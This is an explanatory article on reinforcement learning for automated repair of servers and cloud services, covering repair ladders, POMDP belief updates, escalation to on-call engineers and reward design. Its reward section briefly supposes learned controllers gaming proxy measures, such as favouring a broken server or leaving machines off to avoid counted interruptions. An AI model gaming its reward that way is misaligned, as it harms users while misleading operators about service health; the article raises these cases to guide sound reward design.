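# Reinforcement learning for automated repair of live infrastructure: rewards, learning from outcomes and escalation to people

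## Automated repair of running systems and the basics of reinforcement learning

Automated repair, or remediation, is the use of software to restore a failed server, network or cloud service while the rest of the system keeps running. Most repairs are simple, such as restarting a program, rebooting a machine, moving its work elsewhere or undoing a recent change. Many of them work even when no one knows what caused the failure. For decades, engineers have written rules by hand for choosing which repair to use. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses the results of its earlier choices to make better ones. Researchers and cloud companies have applied it to repair, hoping to get better rules than the hand-written ones.

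### One server stops answering

*Autopilot* (Isard, 2007) describes how Microsoft automatically repaired computers in the clusters behind its search engine. Programs called watchdogs test each computer and report OK, Warning or Error. If any watchdog reports an Error, Autopilot's central controller moves the computer from "Healthy" to "Failure" and assigns it one of four responses: do nothing, reboot, reimage (wipe the disks and reinstall the operating system) or replace. The choice depends on the error and on the computer's recent repair history. A computer that has run for weeks without trouble and then shows one application error may get "do nothing", on the guess that the fault will pass. A computer with a fatal disk error goes straight to replacement. After the repair, the computer enters "Probation". It returns to "Healthy" if it stays free of errors for long enough, and otherwise goes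 back to "Failure" for another repair.

Most data centres have two more responses available. If the work runs in a virtual machine (a software computer that shares a physical host with others), the repair system can migrate the virtual machine to another host. The system can also escalate the incident, which means handing it to the on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to answer alerts at any hour.

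| Response | Time it takes | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | As long as the rules allow | A lasting fault continues |
| Restart the service | About 5 seconds | Operating-system and hardware faults |
| Reboot the machine | About 10 minutes | A corrupted installation, broken hardware |
| Reimage the machine | About 2 hours | Broken hardware; local data is gone |
| Migrate the workload | Varies | A faulty host; sometimes a crashed virtual machine |
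| Replace the hardware | About 2 weeks | Missing capacity until the technician comes |
| Call the on-call engineer | Varies | A longer outage while the engineer reads in |

The durations come from Shani and Meek's *Improving Existing Fault Recovery Policies*. The warning about migration comes from *Instance auto-repair*, in the documentation of Ganeti, an open-source virtual machine manager. The two weeks for a technician fits Isard's description of technicians who went round the data centre only every week or two to replace dead machines, though it looks odd beside the other figures.

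How much a slow repair matters depends on what the operator has promised. A service level objective is a target for the health of a service over a set period. For example, a target of 99.9 percent availability in any 30 days allows about 43 minutes of downtime. If the whole service depends on our one server, a reboot uses nearly a quarter of that allowance and a reimage takes almost three times the allowance. If other servers can take over, users may notice nothing. Isard asked application designers to keep services running, perhaps in degraded form, even with half the computers down.

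Time to recovery is the interval from a failure to the return of normal service. If a system runs for an average of F hours between a recovery and the next failure, and takes an average of R hours to recover, its availability is F / (F + R). When R is small, halving it removes about as much downtime as doubling F. In *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*, Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) took this as a reason to work on faster recovery, since all software fails at some point.

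### The repair ladder

Most automation has tried the least drastic repair that might help, moved to a stronger one if the fault persisted, and called a person last. Engineers already took this strategy for granted in the 1980s. Chao, in *Methods and apparatus for fault recovery*, a patent whose assignment to Bell Communications Research is dated 17 February 1988, called it "often used". Chao's own contribution was to put the sequence into two editable tables. Each type of error adds a weight to the count of one or more repairs, and a repair starts when its count reaches a threshold. The system treats errors that do not recur within a set period as transient and removes them from the count. A failed repair also counts as an error and adds to the count of a stronger repair. The last step is a sound or a light that alerts the staff.

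Azure Kubernetes Service, which runs customers' programs on clusters of servers called nodes, still fixes unhealthy nodes by trying increasingly drastic repairs. According to Microsoft, the service treats a node as unhealthy if it reports itself "not ready" on consecutive checks within ten minutes, or reports nothing for ten minutes. If the node stays unhealthy, the service reboots it, then reimages it, then (on Linux) redeploys it. The service goes through this sequence up to three times, which can take an hour. After that, Microsoft advises the customer to investigate by hand.

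The ladder tries weaker repairs first, which saves time on average if they succeed often enough. Suppose a weaker repair takes c minutes and succeeds with probability p, while a stronger one takes C minutes and always succeeds. Trying the weaker one first takes c + (1 − p)C minutes on average, and going straight to the stronger one takes C, so the weaker one is worth trying whenever p is greater than c/C. A reboot takes 10 minutes and a reimage takes 120, so a reboot is worth trying first if it has more than a one-in-twelve chance of working. For a service restart before a reboot, the threshold is less than one in a hundred. According to Shani and Meek, a ladder is natural when a stronger action fixes at least what a weaker one fixes and repair times climb steeply, often exponentially, from rung to rung. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt loses only the time it takes, which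 is false when a program holds unsaved data in memory, because a restart destroys that data.

Restarting software cures many undiagnosed faults because it frees leaked resources and returns the software to its starting state, which is often the state its developers understand and have tested best. To test how small a restart can be, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, in *A Microrebootable System*, modified an application server so that it could restart one component of a program without restarting the rest. On an auction site with 350 simulated users, restarting a component took under two seconds on average, against about 12 seconds for the whole application and 52 for the server process. They then injected four faults in a row. After one of them, the deliberately crude diagnosis restarted six healthy components unnecessarily, which wasted 4.8 seconds in all. Even so, 425 requests failed, compared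 with 3,916 when the system recovered from the same faults by restarting the whole application. The experiment included only failures that some form of restart can cure, so it supports the claim that restarting the wrong component does little harm in a program built for it, but it doesn't show how often restarting a component is the right repair.

A ladder can be sensible and still waste a good deal of time. Engineers choose its entry rung and the number of tries per rung by hand. In a simulation that suited the ladder well, with costs that quadrupled at every rung, Shani and Meek found that a ladder with three tries per rung cost 221.6 units per incident. A policy that they computed from a model fitted with the true fault labels cost 136.8. (Their setting had four kinds of fault and four kinds of error message.)

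### Why fixed rules age

Engineers disagree about which repairs to try, and in what order, even for the same symptom. When a node goes silent for about ten minutes, the system described in Google Cloud's *Auto-repair nodes* skips the reboot, moves the work off the node and builds a new one. In another Azure product, Service Fabric managed clusters, Microsoft waits 24 hours before the first reboot and redeploys before reimaging, whereas its Kubernetes service reimages first. Each order may suit its own product and customers, but someone had to guess it for a particular set of machines and programs.

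Those machines and programs change. New hardware fails in new ways, and *Hardware remediation at scale*, a paper on Facebook's repair system, gives this as the reason for adding machine learning to it. Isard mentions computers that would suddenly lose track of half their memory until someone rebooted them; the operators had to write a new watchdog for that fault. Changes in workload matter as much. Reimaging is harmless on a search server whose data exists in many copies elsewhere, but when applications that store data moved onto Autopilot, reimaging threatened to wipe copies that the application might still have rescued from the good disks. The best response to the same symptom had changed. Chao saw the general problem in 1988 and made the tables editable because faults and the right responses to them shift over the life of a system, though a person still had to notice the shift and make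 the edits.

In 2001 IBM proposed automating more of that work. Its autonomic computing programme, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and breathing, called for computer systems that would configure, heal, optimize and protect themselves while people set only general policies. Isard thought this more ambitious than Autopilot, which mostly provided the mechanisms for carrying out policies that people had written. Autopilot followed the more modest approach of recovery-oriented computing, which Fox, in *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, sums up as making recovery fast and reducing operations to a few simple actions such as "reboot". This approach turned out to suit machine learning, because a system that applies a short list of standard actions thousands of times, and logs each one, produces good training data. Isard's colleagues were already running machine-learning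 experiments on Autopilot's logs to improve its hand-set thresholds. Facebook similarly introduced a service in 2011 that took failed servers out of production and requested their physical repair without human intervention, and by 2020 its engineers were using learned predictions to choose repairs.

### The incident as a learning problem

Learning a repair rule from results requires describing the incident in the terms of reinforcement learning. The *state* is what the software can observe when it chooses an action: which watchdog reported an error, and which repairs the machine has already had. The *actions* are the rows of the table above. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action. *Toward Automatic Policy Refinement in Repair Services for Large Distributed Systems* (Goldszmidt, Budiu and colleagues) gives examples from a Microsoft repair service: if the machine is on probation,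 do nothing; if it has had one reboot, reboot it again; if it is dead, call an operator. A hand-written ladder is also a policy by this definition. The *reward* is the number that training maximizes. In repair, a cost is usually easier to use. A cost is a negative reward, such as the minutes from alert to recovery.

The simplest version is the *bandit*, in which the learner makes one choice per incident and that choice does not affect later incidents. The learner keeps the average downtime that followed each action and picks the action with the lowest average. If the nth use of an action leads to a downtime of d minutes, its average Q becomes Q + (d − Q)/n. But if the first machine the learner reimages has a broken disk, and a technician takes two weeks to replace it, the average for reimaging becomes two weeks. The learner then never picks reimaging again, so it never finds out that the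 first case was bad luck. The remedy is *exploration*, in which the learner occasionally tries an action that does not look best, to learn its effect.

A bandit also misses something plain in the server example, which is that a failed reboot changes the problem. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, captures this. In an MDP each action yields a reward (or cost) and moves the system to a new state with some probability. Let V(s) be the lowest expected cost from state s until recovery. It satisfies

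V(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where C(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

Suppose a reboot takes 10 minutes and reimaging takes 120. A first reboot cures 70 percent of silent servers, a second cures 5 percent of the rest, and reimaging cures them all. At the start of the incident, rebooting and then reimaging if that fails takes 10 + 0.30 × 120 = 46 minutes on average, compared with 120 for reimaging at once. After one failed reboot, reimaging still takes 120 minutes, but trying a second reboot first takes an average of 10 + 0.95 × 120 = 124. The best policy is therefore to reboot once, then reimage if the server is still silent. A bandit that treated first and second reboots as the same action would estimate one success rate for both and could not find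 this policy. In practice, the repair system also sees only the symptoms, not the fault itself. Littman, Ravi and colleagues addressed this problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomic Network Repair*, which framed network repair as a learning problem.

Exploration is the part of reinforcement learning least suited to a live service. Shani and Meek doubt that any large data centre would let a learner try every action in every state, because the wrong ones are too expensive. *Deoxys* (2024), on repair in a large cloud, warns that methods that learn in production may do worse than the existing rules while they explore. The alternative is offline learning, which uses only the records of past repairs. But these records lack any sequence of actions that the old rules never took. If the rules only moved from weaker repairs to stronger ones, the records contain no example of a strong repair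 followed by a weak one, and collecting more data under the same rules would not show what that sequence would have done.

### Three questions

A learned policy must determine which repair to make, what counts as a good result, and when to hand the incident to a person.

Facebook (2020) describes a learned system for choosing repairs that keeps part of the ladder. Its engineers set a separate confidence threshold for each repair, based on the consequences of right and wrong predictions, and in some cases they still put a reboot or a firmware upgrade before work on the hardware.

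Defining a good result is harder than it sounds. When Azure's Kubernetes service logs that a node has finished rebooting, the entry doesn't show whether the node is healthy. Counts of completed requests can also mislead. Candea and colleagues found that some failures raised this count, because slow operations failed at once and the simulated users went on to make many quick, trivial requests. A learner rewarded for completed requests could therefore come to favour a broken server.

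Escalating a repair to a person does not guarantee safety. Isard pointed out that many data-centre failures come from people trying to fix an earlier problem, and wanted developers not to rely on warnings to bring in a human. Alibaba Cloud's *Customize auto repair* is more cautious and lets customers require a person's approval for any step of a repair. Some limits are automatic. Autopilot caps the number of machines under repair at one time, so that a faulty watchdog cannot reboot a whole cluster, and Google Cloud repairs fewer nodes in parallel as more of them fail.

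The evidence on these questions is uneven. Repair records come from real failures and mainly show which repairs work, but they cover only the repairs that the old rules tried. Test systems allow free exploration because researchers can break them on purpose (fault injection), but the faults are limited to those the researchers thought of. Production deployments show whether customers were better off. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) reports 26 percent fewer virtual machine interruptions with its system, Narya, than with the fixed strategy that Narya replaced. Outage reports describe the rare, large failures that such averages can hide. Those reports and studies of people on call are the main sources of evidence on when handing a problem over to a person helps.

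## Theory: choosing a repair when the fault is uncertain

A server that stops responding may have hung software, a corrupted installation or a dead disk, and these can look the same from outside. The repair system can run tests to narrow down the fault, or it can try a repair and check whether it works. Both take time while users wait. The theory of repair under uncertainty covers how to choose which to do first, and what to do next if that fails.

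### Tests, repairs and a list of possible faults

Littman and colleagues call their version of the problem *cost-sensitive fault remediation*. One fault from a known set has occurred, and the system has not identified which. Test and repair actions both take time. A test returns 0 or 1, depending on the fault, and a repair returns 1 if it restores service and 0 if it fails. The system always receives the result, and the aim is to restore service in the shortest expected time.

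Each action has a fixed outcome for each fault, so everything the system has learned so far comes down to a set b of faults that are still possible. An action a splits this set into b₀, the faults for which its outcome is 0, and b₁, the faults for which it is 1. The expected cost of taking action a, and then acting as well as possible, is

Q(b, a) = P(b₀ | b) [c(b₀, a) + V(b₀)] + P(b₁ | b) [c(b₁, a) + V(b₁)],

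where c is the cost of the action itself and V(b) is the lowest Q(b, a) over all actions. The equation is recursive, since V(b₀) and V(b₁) come from the same formula applied to smaller sets. A successful repair ends the recursion with a future cost of zero. Tests with only one possible outcome, and repairs that cannot work for any fault in the set, get an infinite cost, which rules them out.

Littman and colleagues illustrate this with a computer that has lost its network connection through fault A (probability 0.25) or fault B (probability 0.75).

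| Action | Kind | If the fault is A | If the fault is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnsLookup | Test | 0, in 2,500 ms | 0, in 2,500 ms |
| DefaultGateway | Test | 0, in 50 ms | 1, in 50 ms |
| PingIP | Test | 0, in 50 ms | 1, in 250 ms |
| RenewLease | Repair | Works, in 2,500 ms | Fails, in 1,000 ms |
| UseCachedIP | Repair | Fails, in 10,000 ms | Works, in 25,000 ms |
| FixIP | Repair | Works, in 20,000 ms | Works, in 20,000 ms |

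It is easiest to work backwards. For fault A the cheapest cure is RenewLease, at 2,500 ms. For fault B it is FixIP, at 20,000 ms. DnsLookup returns 0 either way, so it is useless here. Each of the other two tests identifies the fault, and they differ only in what they cost to run:

DefaultGateway first: 0.25 × (50 + 2,500) + 0.75 × (50 + 20,000) = 15,675 ms

PingIP first: 0.25 × (50 + 2,500) + 0.75 × (250 + 20,000) = 15,825 ms

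The best policy is therefore to check the default gateway, then run RenewLease if the result is 0 and FixIP if it is 1.

The choice between the two tests hardly matters, but skipping the test takes longer. Running FixIP at once takes 20,000 ms. Running RenewLease at once, and then FixIP if that fails, takes 0.25 × 2,500 + 0.75 × (1,000 + 20,000) = 16,375 ms on average. This is much faster because a failed renewal also shows that the fault is B. If the fault were known in advance, the average would be 15,625 ms, so a test that identifies the fault is worth running only if it takes less than the difference, 750 ms. If it takes longer, it is better to try RenewLease and learn from the result.

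### The network experiment

Littman and colleagues also built a working version on a Windows XP computer, with twelve tests and the same three repairs. About every two minutes, a separate "breaker" program damaged the network settings with one of seven faults, chosen at random. Four faults set a wrong fixed value for the netmask, gateway, IP address or DNS server. The other three involved DHCP, the protocol by which a network lends a computer its settings. They switched the DNS server to DHCP without a lease, did the same to the IP address, or dropped an existing lease. The aim was to minimize repair time.

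The learner had no list of these faults, so it treated each past episode as a separate possible fault, described by the outcomes recorded in it, and planned with those. After 95 episodes, or a little over three hours of breakage, it had a policy that began by pinging the gateway. It used RenewLease only if the gateway ping, PingIP and DnsLookup all failed, and then tried UseCachedIP if RenewLease didn't work. In almost all other cases it tried UseCachedIP first and then the slower FixIP.

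Two branches were wrong because they went straight to FixIP without trying UseCachedIP, the quicker repair. Littman and colleagues attributed this to too little exploration. More episodes of the same kind might not expose the mistake, because a successful FixIP ends the episode without showing whether UseCachedIP would also have worked. Littman and colleagues judged by inspection that the rest of the policy suited the test domain perfectly. They give no repair times for the learned policy or for a hand-written one, so the experiment shows that a program can learn a sensible repair policy on a live machine, but not how much time the policy saves.

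### Updating the belief after a failed repair

In the companion paper, *An Instance-Based State Representation for Network Repair*, Littman, Ravi and colleagues (2004) note that the model shares elements with the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra give the standard account of POMDPs in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. A POMDP is an MDP whose true state is hidden. After each action the system receives an observation, and the POMDP specifies the probability of each observation in each state.

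This drops the assumption that an action always has the same outcome for the same fault. Shani and Meek treat the unreliability of both repairs and tests as basic to error recovery. A reboot may fail once and succeed the next time. A watchdog may report an error on a machine that works, or report a broken machine as healthy. A set of possible faults can't represent evidence of this kind, which makes some faults less likely without excluding them. The system instead keeps a *belief state*, a probability b(s) for every state s, and updates it by Bayes' rule. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

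b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a),

where the sum runs over the old states s. The sum works out where the action probably left the machine. The factor in front then gives more weight to the states that fit the new observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The system needs no other record of the past. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) describes the belief state as, in effect, a lossless compression of the whole history.

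Suppose that 71.5 percent of silent servers have hung software, which a reboot cures 98 percent of the time, and that the rest have a corrupted installation, which a reboot never cures. The first reboot works in 70 percent of cases. If it fails, either the software is still hung, which has a probability of 0.715 × 0.02 = 0.0143, or the installation is corrupted, which has a probability of 0.285. The probability of hung software has fallen from 71.5 percent to 0.0143 / (0.0143 + 0.285), or 4.8 percent, so a second reboot has about a 5 percent chance of working. The second reboot is just as likely to cure hung software as the first, but the first one's failure is strong evidence that the installation is corrupted.

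### When to stop

The equation for cost-sensitive fault remediation can't rank policies if a possible fault has no available repair. If the example included a third fault, however rare, that none of the three repairs could cure, the expected cost would be infinite once the system had excluded A and B, so every policy would have an infinite expected cost from the start. An unplugged cable would be such a fault. The network experiment had a test for one, called PluggedIn, but software can't reconnect a cable.

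Shani and Meek add an action that ends the repair session from any state. If the machine is still broken, this action calls a technician, who always repairs it at a very high cost. If the machine is healthy, ending the session costs nothing. The best policy therefore never costs more than calling the technician immediately. But the model also assigns no cost to calling a technician for a healthy machine, which is unrealistic.

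With such an action in the model, it is possible to calculate two decisions about stopping. One is when to declare the machine repaired. Suppose a server has a 70 percent chance of being healthy after its first reboot, and a watchdog reports OK for 99 percent of healthy servers and 10 percent of broken ones. After one OK, the probability that the server is still broken is 0.03 / 0.723, or about 4 percent. After a second, it is about 0.4 percent. If declaring success too early adds 120 minutes of unnoticed outage, stopping after the first OK adds an expected five minutes of outage, so a second check that takes one minute is worth the wait. Autopilot's probation period serves the same purpose as the second check. However, the arithmetic assumes that the two checks err independently, and a watchdog that can't detect a particular fault will report OK every time.

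The other decision is when to give up on a repair, which depends on how quickly people can fix the server as well as on the fault. As on the repair ladder, a repair is worth trying only if its chance of success exceeds the time it takes divided by the time the fallback takes. This rules out the second reboot. If the only fallback is a technician who can't come for two weeks, a two-hour reimage is worth trying at any chance above 0.6 percent. If an engineer can restore the server in 30 minutes, even the first reboot needs a one-in-three chance.

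### Controllers that settle for a good policy

Finding the best policy for a POMDP is very hard in general. In *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014) studied policies that must reach a goal with probability 1, much as a repair must eventually restore service, and asked how low their expected cost can be. If costs can be any integers, including negative ones, no algorithm can approximate this minimum in every case. If all costs are positive, as with downtime, an algorithm can approximate it, but the minimum can grow double-exponentially with the size of the model.

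Practical controllers therefore use approximations, and bounds show how much slower an approximation could be than the best policy. In the two-fault example, no policy can take less than the 15,625 ms needed when the fault is known in advance. The policy that checks the gateway first takes 15,675 ms, so it is at most 50 ms slower than the best policy, and we can establish this without working out any other policy.

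In *Automatic Recovery Using Bounded Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Joshi, Sanders and colleagues (2006) proved lower bounds on the cost of recovery and built a controller that uses them. Many planning methods discount future costs to keep the totals finite, but discounting makes little sense in repair, where a minute of downtime is as bad at the end of an incident as at the start. They showed that their bounds converge without discounting, and proved that a suitable controller using the bounds eventually stops testing and repairing. In simulations of an e-commerce system, their controller clearly outperformed one that used heuristics in place of the bounds. In *Stochastic-Model-Driven Adaptation and Recovery in Distributed Systems*, Joshi (2007) extended the approach into a general framework in which the controller chooses at each step between gathering information and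 making progress on the repair.

These guarantees apply to the model. Shani and Meek pointed out that an earlier version of this work assumed that the chance of each monitor detecting each failure and the effect of each repair were already known. Operators rarely have those numbers, so Shani and Meek estimated them from repair logs.

Hammar and Li (2026), in *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout*, describe a controller for services that run as many copies, or replicas. Every 30 seconds, the controller either leaves each replica alone or restarts it with a new operating system. It observes only how many alerts each replica has raised. The penalty is 0.2 per step for leaving a faulty replica alone and 1 for restarting a healthy one. On their testbed, they added a penalty of 20 for any step in which too many replicas were down or restarting for the service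 to work. One failed replica makes others more likely to fail, so the belief state needs a probability for every combination of working and failed replicas. There are 1,024 combinations for ten replicas and about 10¹⁵ for fifty.

Their method, called rollout, starts from a simple rule that restarts any replica whose probability of failure exceeds 0.9. For each possible next action, it simulates what would happen if the simple rule were used for every later action, and it picks the action with the lowest simulated cost. To limit computation, it chooses actions one replica at a time and approximates the belief with 50 random samples. On the testbed, with ten real replicas and injected failures, rollout had a cost of 146, compared with 209 for the simple rule alone. The average time from failure to recovery was 1.3 steps, compared with 15.1 under a policy that restarted each replica every 20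 steps regardless of alerts.

The comparison with 209 is more informative, since a fixed timetable ignores the alerts. Even so, Hammar and Li chose the 0.9 threshold by hand and fitted the model's alert statistics on the same testbed. A faster variant chooses for all replicas in parallel. In one simulation of 70 replicas, it did worse than the simple rule (591 against 413) when each replica's controller assumed the others would follow that rule. Training a neural network to predict the others' choices brought the cost back below that of the simple rule.

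### When one choice is enough and when order matters

A bandit is enough for the many repair decisions in which the system makes one choice per incident and a fixed procedure handles whatever follows. Azure's Narya, for example, picks an action for a host that it expects to fail, and learns which actions work best by Thompson sampling (choosing each action with the probability that it is the best). Choosing which rung of a repair ladder to start on can also be a bandit problem, as long as the learner counts the whole downtime of the incident against that first choice. A bandit could even choose among complete sequences of repairs, but with six repairs there are already 120 ways to try three different ones in order, and the learner would need data on each.

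When a device has exactly one faulty component, a simple rule can find the cheapest order in which to try repairs. In *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, Breese and Heckerman suppose that repairing component i costs Cᵢ and cures the device with probability pᵢ. If repairs i and j are next to each other in a sequence, putting i first saves the cost of j whenever i is the faulty part, an expected saving of pᵢCⱼ. Putting j first has an expected saving of pⱼCᵢ. So i should come first if pᵢ/Cᵢ is greater than pⱼ/Cⱼ, and the cheapest sequence runs from the highest ratio to the lowest. This holds only if each repair cures a different fault and earlier steps don't change the cost of later ones.

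A repair ladder breaks the first of those conditions. Suppose a restart takes 4 minutes and cures half of all cases, while a reboot takes 5 minutes and cures those plus another tenth of all cases. A reimage takes two hours and cures everything. The restart has the best ratio of cure probability to time, but the full repair takes 54.5 minutes on average when it starts with the restart and 53 when it starts with the reboot.

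The case for a sequential model is clearer when a repair destroys evidence. Suppose a program leaks memory and crashes every day. Saving a copy of its memory takes three minutes and restarting it takes seconds. The copy may help engineers find the leak, but the system must save it before restarting, because a restart erases the evidence. A bandit that scores each action by how soon service returns will learn never to save the copy, because saving it does not restore service. Yet if the leak would otherwise cause another 20 outages of ten minutes each, and the copy gives engineers an even chance of fixing it, taking three minutes to save the copy prevents an expected 100 minutes of downtime.

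Handling this requires a state that records whether the evidence still exists or someone has saved it, and a cost function that includes later incidents. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025), on recovery from cyberattacks, meets the first requirement by including in its state whether the system has preserved the forensic evidence. Some engineers instead set the order of steps by hand. NVIDIA's *Fault Remediation*, a module that requests repairs for faulty cluster nodes, has an optional step that collects logs before the module requests a reboot or replacement.

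### Faults and repairs outside the model

All these methods choose from a fixed list of actions. If the right repair is to undo a configuration change and the list has only reboots and reimages, even the best policy can't choose it. Designers can reduce this problem by adding actions that aren't repairs. The list in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) includes escalating to a person, asking for more evidence and doing nothing.

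Faults missing from the model are more dangerous, because the system can become confident in a wrong diagnosis. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, so the belief shifts to whichever listed fault best fits the symptoms. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which adds belief tracking to language-model planners, acknowledges that none of its guarantees hold when the model is wrong, and that classical planners have the same weakness. Learning during operation helps only in part, because the best of several wrong models may still lead to a harmful repair. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) studies a learner that assigns the true model zero probability, and proves that its estimates converge to the best fit among the models it does consider.

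Breese and Heckerman's remedy is to include an "all other" fault that only a service call can fix. Suppose this unlisted fault has a prior probability of 1 percent, hung software 71 percent and a corrupted installation 28 percent. After a failed reboot, the probability of the unlisted fault rises to about 3 percent. If reimaging cures 99 percent of the listed faults and also fails, the probability rises to 77 percent, and calling a person becomes the obvious choice. The method is vulnerable to errors in the 99 percent figure, because a system that underestimates how often its repairs work will keep retrying them for too long.

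Breese and Heckerman also assume a single fault, arguing that two components rarely fail at once. That is reasonable for a printer, but replicas that share a software version or a region can fail together, as Hammar and Li stress. The single-fault assumption also produces wrong updates when one machine has two faults. If a reboot clears hung software but the disk is failing too, the alarm stays on, and the update wrongly rules out that the software was hung. Shani and Meek allow any combination of faults on a machine, which doubles the state space with every fault added, but they still assume that machines fail independently.

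Their model also assumes that repairs never cause new faults. So does *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026), which tested a POMDP controller on a simulated system of six modules. The paper suggests adding a small probability that a repair disrupts a healthy system, which would penalize needless intervention. It also assumes that repairs take effect at once. Without that assumption, the state must record whether a repair is still under way, or the controller may mistake a slow reboot for a failed one.

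Even a successful repair makes old observations unreliable. Breese and Heckerman give the example of a printer icon that turns grey when the network connection drops. Once someone restores the connection, the earlier observation of a grey icon is no longer evidence about the present. They use two copies of the model, one for before the repair and one for after, and assume that the connection affects the icon in the same way in both. Reimaging a server with a newer software version can also make that assumption false, because the same alert may then have a different cause.

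## Theory: turning service health into a reward

A planner should compare repairs by expected downtime only if downtime is the right thing to minimize. Operators also track failed requests, slow responses, interruptions and money, and the best repair by one measure may not be the best by another. All of these measures are only proxies for service health, and training improves the chosen one by whatever means the available actions allow. An engineer therefore has to ask which repairs each measure favours, and how a program could improve the measure without helping any users.

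### What each measure favours

Downtime is the total time for which a service does not work. A reward based on minimising downtime favours the quickest route back to service, however many interruptions that involves, and treats a minute at three in the morning the same as a minute at noon. Availability ranks outcomes in the same order as downtime, but the ranking changes if the learner gets a reward only for meeting an availability target. With a target of 99.9 percent over 30 days, the first 43 minutes of downtime do not reduce the reward, and neither does further downtime in that period once the service has missed the target.

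Error rate is the fraction of requests that fail. It gives busy hours more weight, so a learner has a reason to put off a disruptive reimage until night, which most operators would want. But a repair can lower the rate by changing which requests arrive. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for software that handles a continuous stream of incidents, instead measures the total amount of user traffic that met errors or excessive delays.

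*REACH* (Bai, Islam and colleagues, 2025) trains a program to move parts of an application between distant data centres and machines close to the user. After each move, the program's reward depends on how much the whole application's latency, the time a request takes, has changed. If the reward is the latency before the move minus the latency after it, the rewards add up to the total improvement. Going from 100 ms to 80 and then to 60 earns 20 + 20 = 40, and moving a service back and forth earns nothing overall. But the total is the same whether the second move comes a minute or an hour after the first, so it doesn't reflect how long users had the slower service.

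Many operators instead measure the share of requests that finish within a limit. With a limit of 200 ms, cutting a request from 210 ms to 190 ms improves the score, while cutting one from ten seconds to three does not. A learner will therefore concentrate on requests that narrowly miss the limit and neglect the slowest ones.

Measuring servers and outages in money lets a reward compare them. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026), a benchmark for autoscaling (adding and removing copies of a service as traffic changes), uses a reward that balances infrastructure cost against compliance with service level objectives. A reward measured in money leaves out any harm that nobody has priced. Suppose a spare server that would prevent poor service costs $50 a day, and the contract requires a $30 refund for each day of poor service. A learner that minimizes these costs will accept poor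 service every day, because the refund is cheaper than the server and the reward doesn't count the customers who leave.

### Azure's interruption rate

For Azure's Narya, Levy and colleagues chose to count interruptions. They define the Annual Interruption Rate, or AIR, over any period as

AIR = (interruptions / VM-days) × 365 × 100,

where one VM-day is one virtual machine running for one day. Two interruptions in 1,000 VM-days give 2 / 1,000 × 365 × 100 = 73. At that rate, a customer with 100 virtual machines would expect 73 interruptions a year. An interruption here is mainly a reboot or a loss of heartbeats, the regular signals that show a machine is running. Azure tracks drops in performance separately, under the name AIR-blips.

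Levy and colleagues give four reasons for preferring this rate to availability. Long incidents had become rare at Azure and short interruptions more common. Even a short interruption can spoil an application such as a game. A database may need time to recover after its virtual machine returns, so its users wait longer than the machine was down. Customers had also indicated that frequent interruptions can annoy them more than a single longer one.

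The choice of measure can reverse a decision. The table compares two outcomes for a hypothetical virtual machine that serves 100 requests a second for 30 days.

| Measure | Ten interruptions of 30 seconds | One interruption of 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Availability | 99.988 percent | 99.977 percent |
| Failed requests | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| AIR, for this machine alone | 12,167 | 1,217 |
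| Downtime if a database needs 2 more minutes each time | 25 minutes | 12 minutes |

The ten short interruptions are better by downtime, availability or failed requests, but ten times worse by AIR. The last row shows that this disagreement depends partly on whether downtime includes the application's recovery time. If the application needs r minutes to recover after each interruption, users lose 10 × (0.5 + r) minutes with the ten short interruptions and 10 + r minutes with the single long one. The two are equal when r is 5/9 of a minute, or about 33 seconds. If the application recovers more slowly than that, the single long interruption is also better by downtime as users experience it.

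AIR does not measure how long interruptions last. Levy and colleagues describe a host that failed at 01:09 and left 17 virtual machines offline until Azure recreated them elsewhere at 02:23. This counts as 17 interruptions, and would have even if the machines had come back within a minute. The omission matters little for Narya, which acts before the failure, when it may still prevent the interruption. After a crash, a learner penalized only for AIR would have no incentive to restore service quickly. It might even score better by leaving the machines off, since a machine that is down cannot be interrupted again. A system that repairs failures after they happen therefore also needs a penalty for duration.

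### Adding measures together

Engineers usually combine several measures into one reward, most simply as a weighted sum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Job Scheduling and Resource Management in Cloud Computing* (2025), a review, lists utilization, throughput, infrastructure cost, energy and load balance among the goals included in rewards for cloud provisioning.

*Learning to Remember* (Shaikh, Reali and Femminella, 2026) gives a fully specified example from autoscaling. Once a minute, the program receives a weighted sum of four scores.

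| Score | Weight | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Average latency | 0.55 | 1 up to 20 ms, falling to 0.5 at 50 ms; beyond that, between 0 and −1 |
| Processor use | 0.25 | 1 within 10 points of a target, falling towards 0 further away |
| Successful requests | 0.12 | 1 if at least 99 percent succeed; otherwise the logarithm of the share that succeeds |
| Stability | 0.08 | −0.1 for each copy added or removed, or −0.5 each if the change is more than two copies |

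They tuned the weights by trial and error, with latency as the main priority. But a weight alone does not show how much a score affects the reward, because the scores have different ranges. Stability has the smallest weight, yet adding ten copies at once lowers the reward by 0.08 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.40, which is most of the 0.55 available for perfect latency. The score for successful requests drops sharply between 99 and 98 percent. If the logarithm is natural, that drop lowers the reward by about 0.12, and a further fall from 98 to 50 percent lowers it by only another 0.08.

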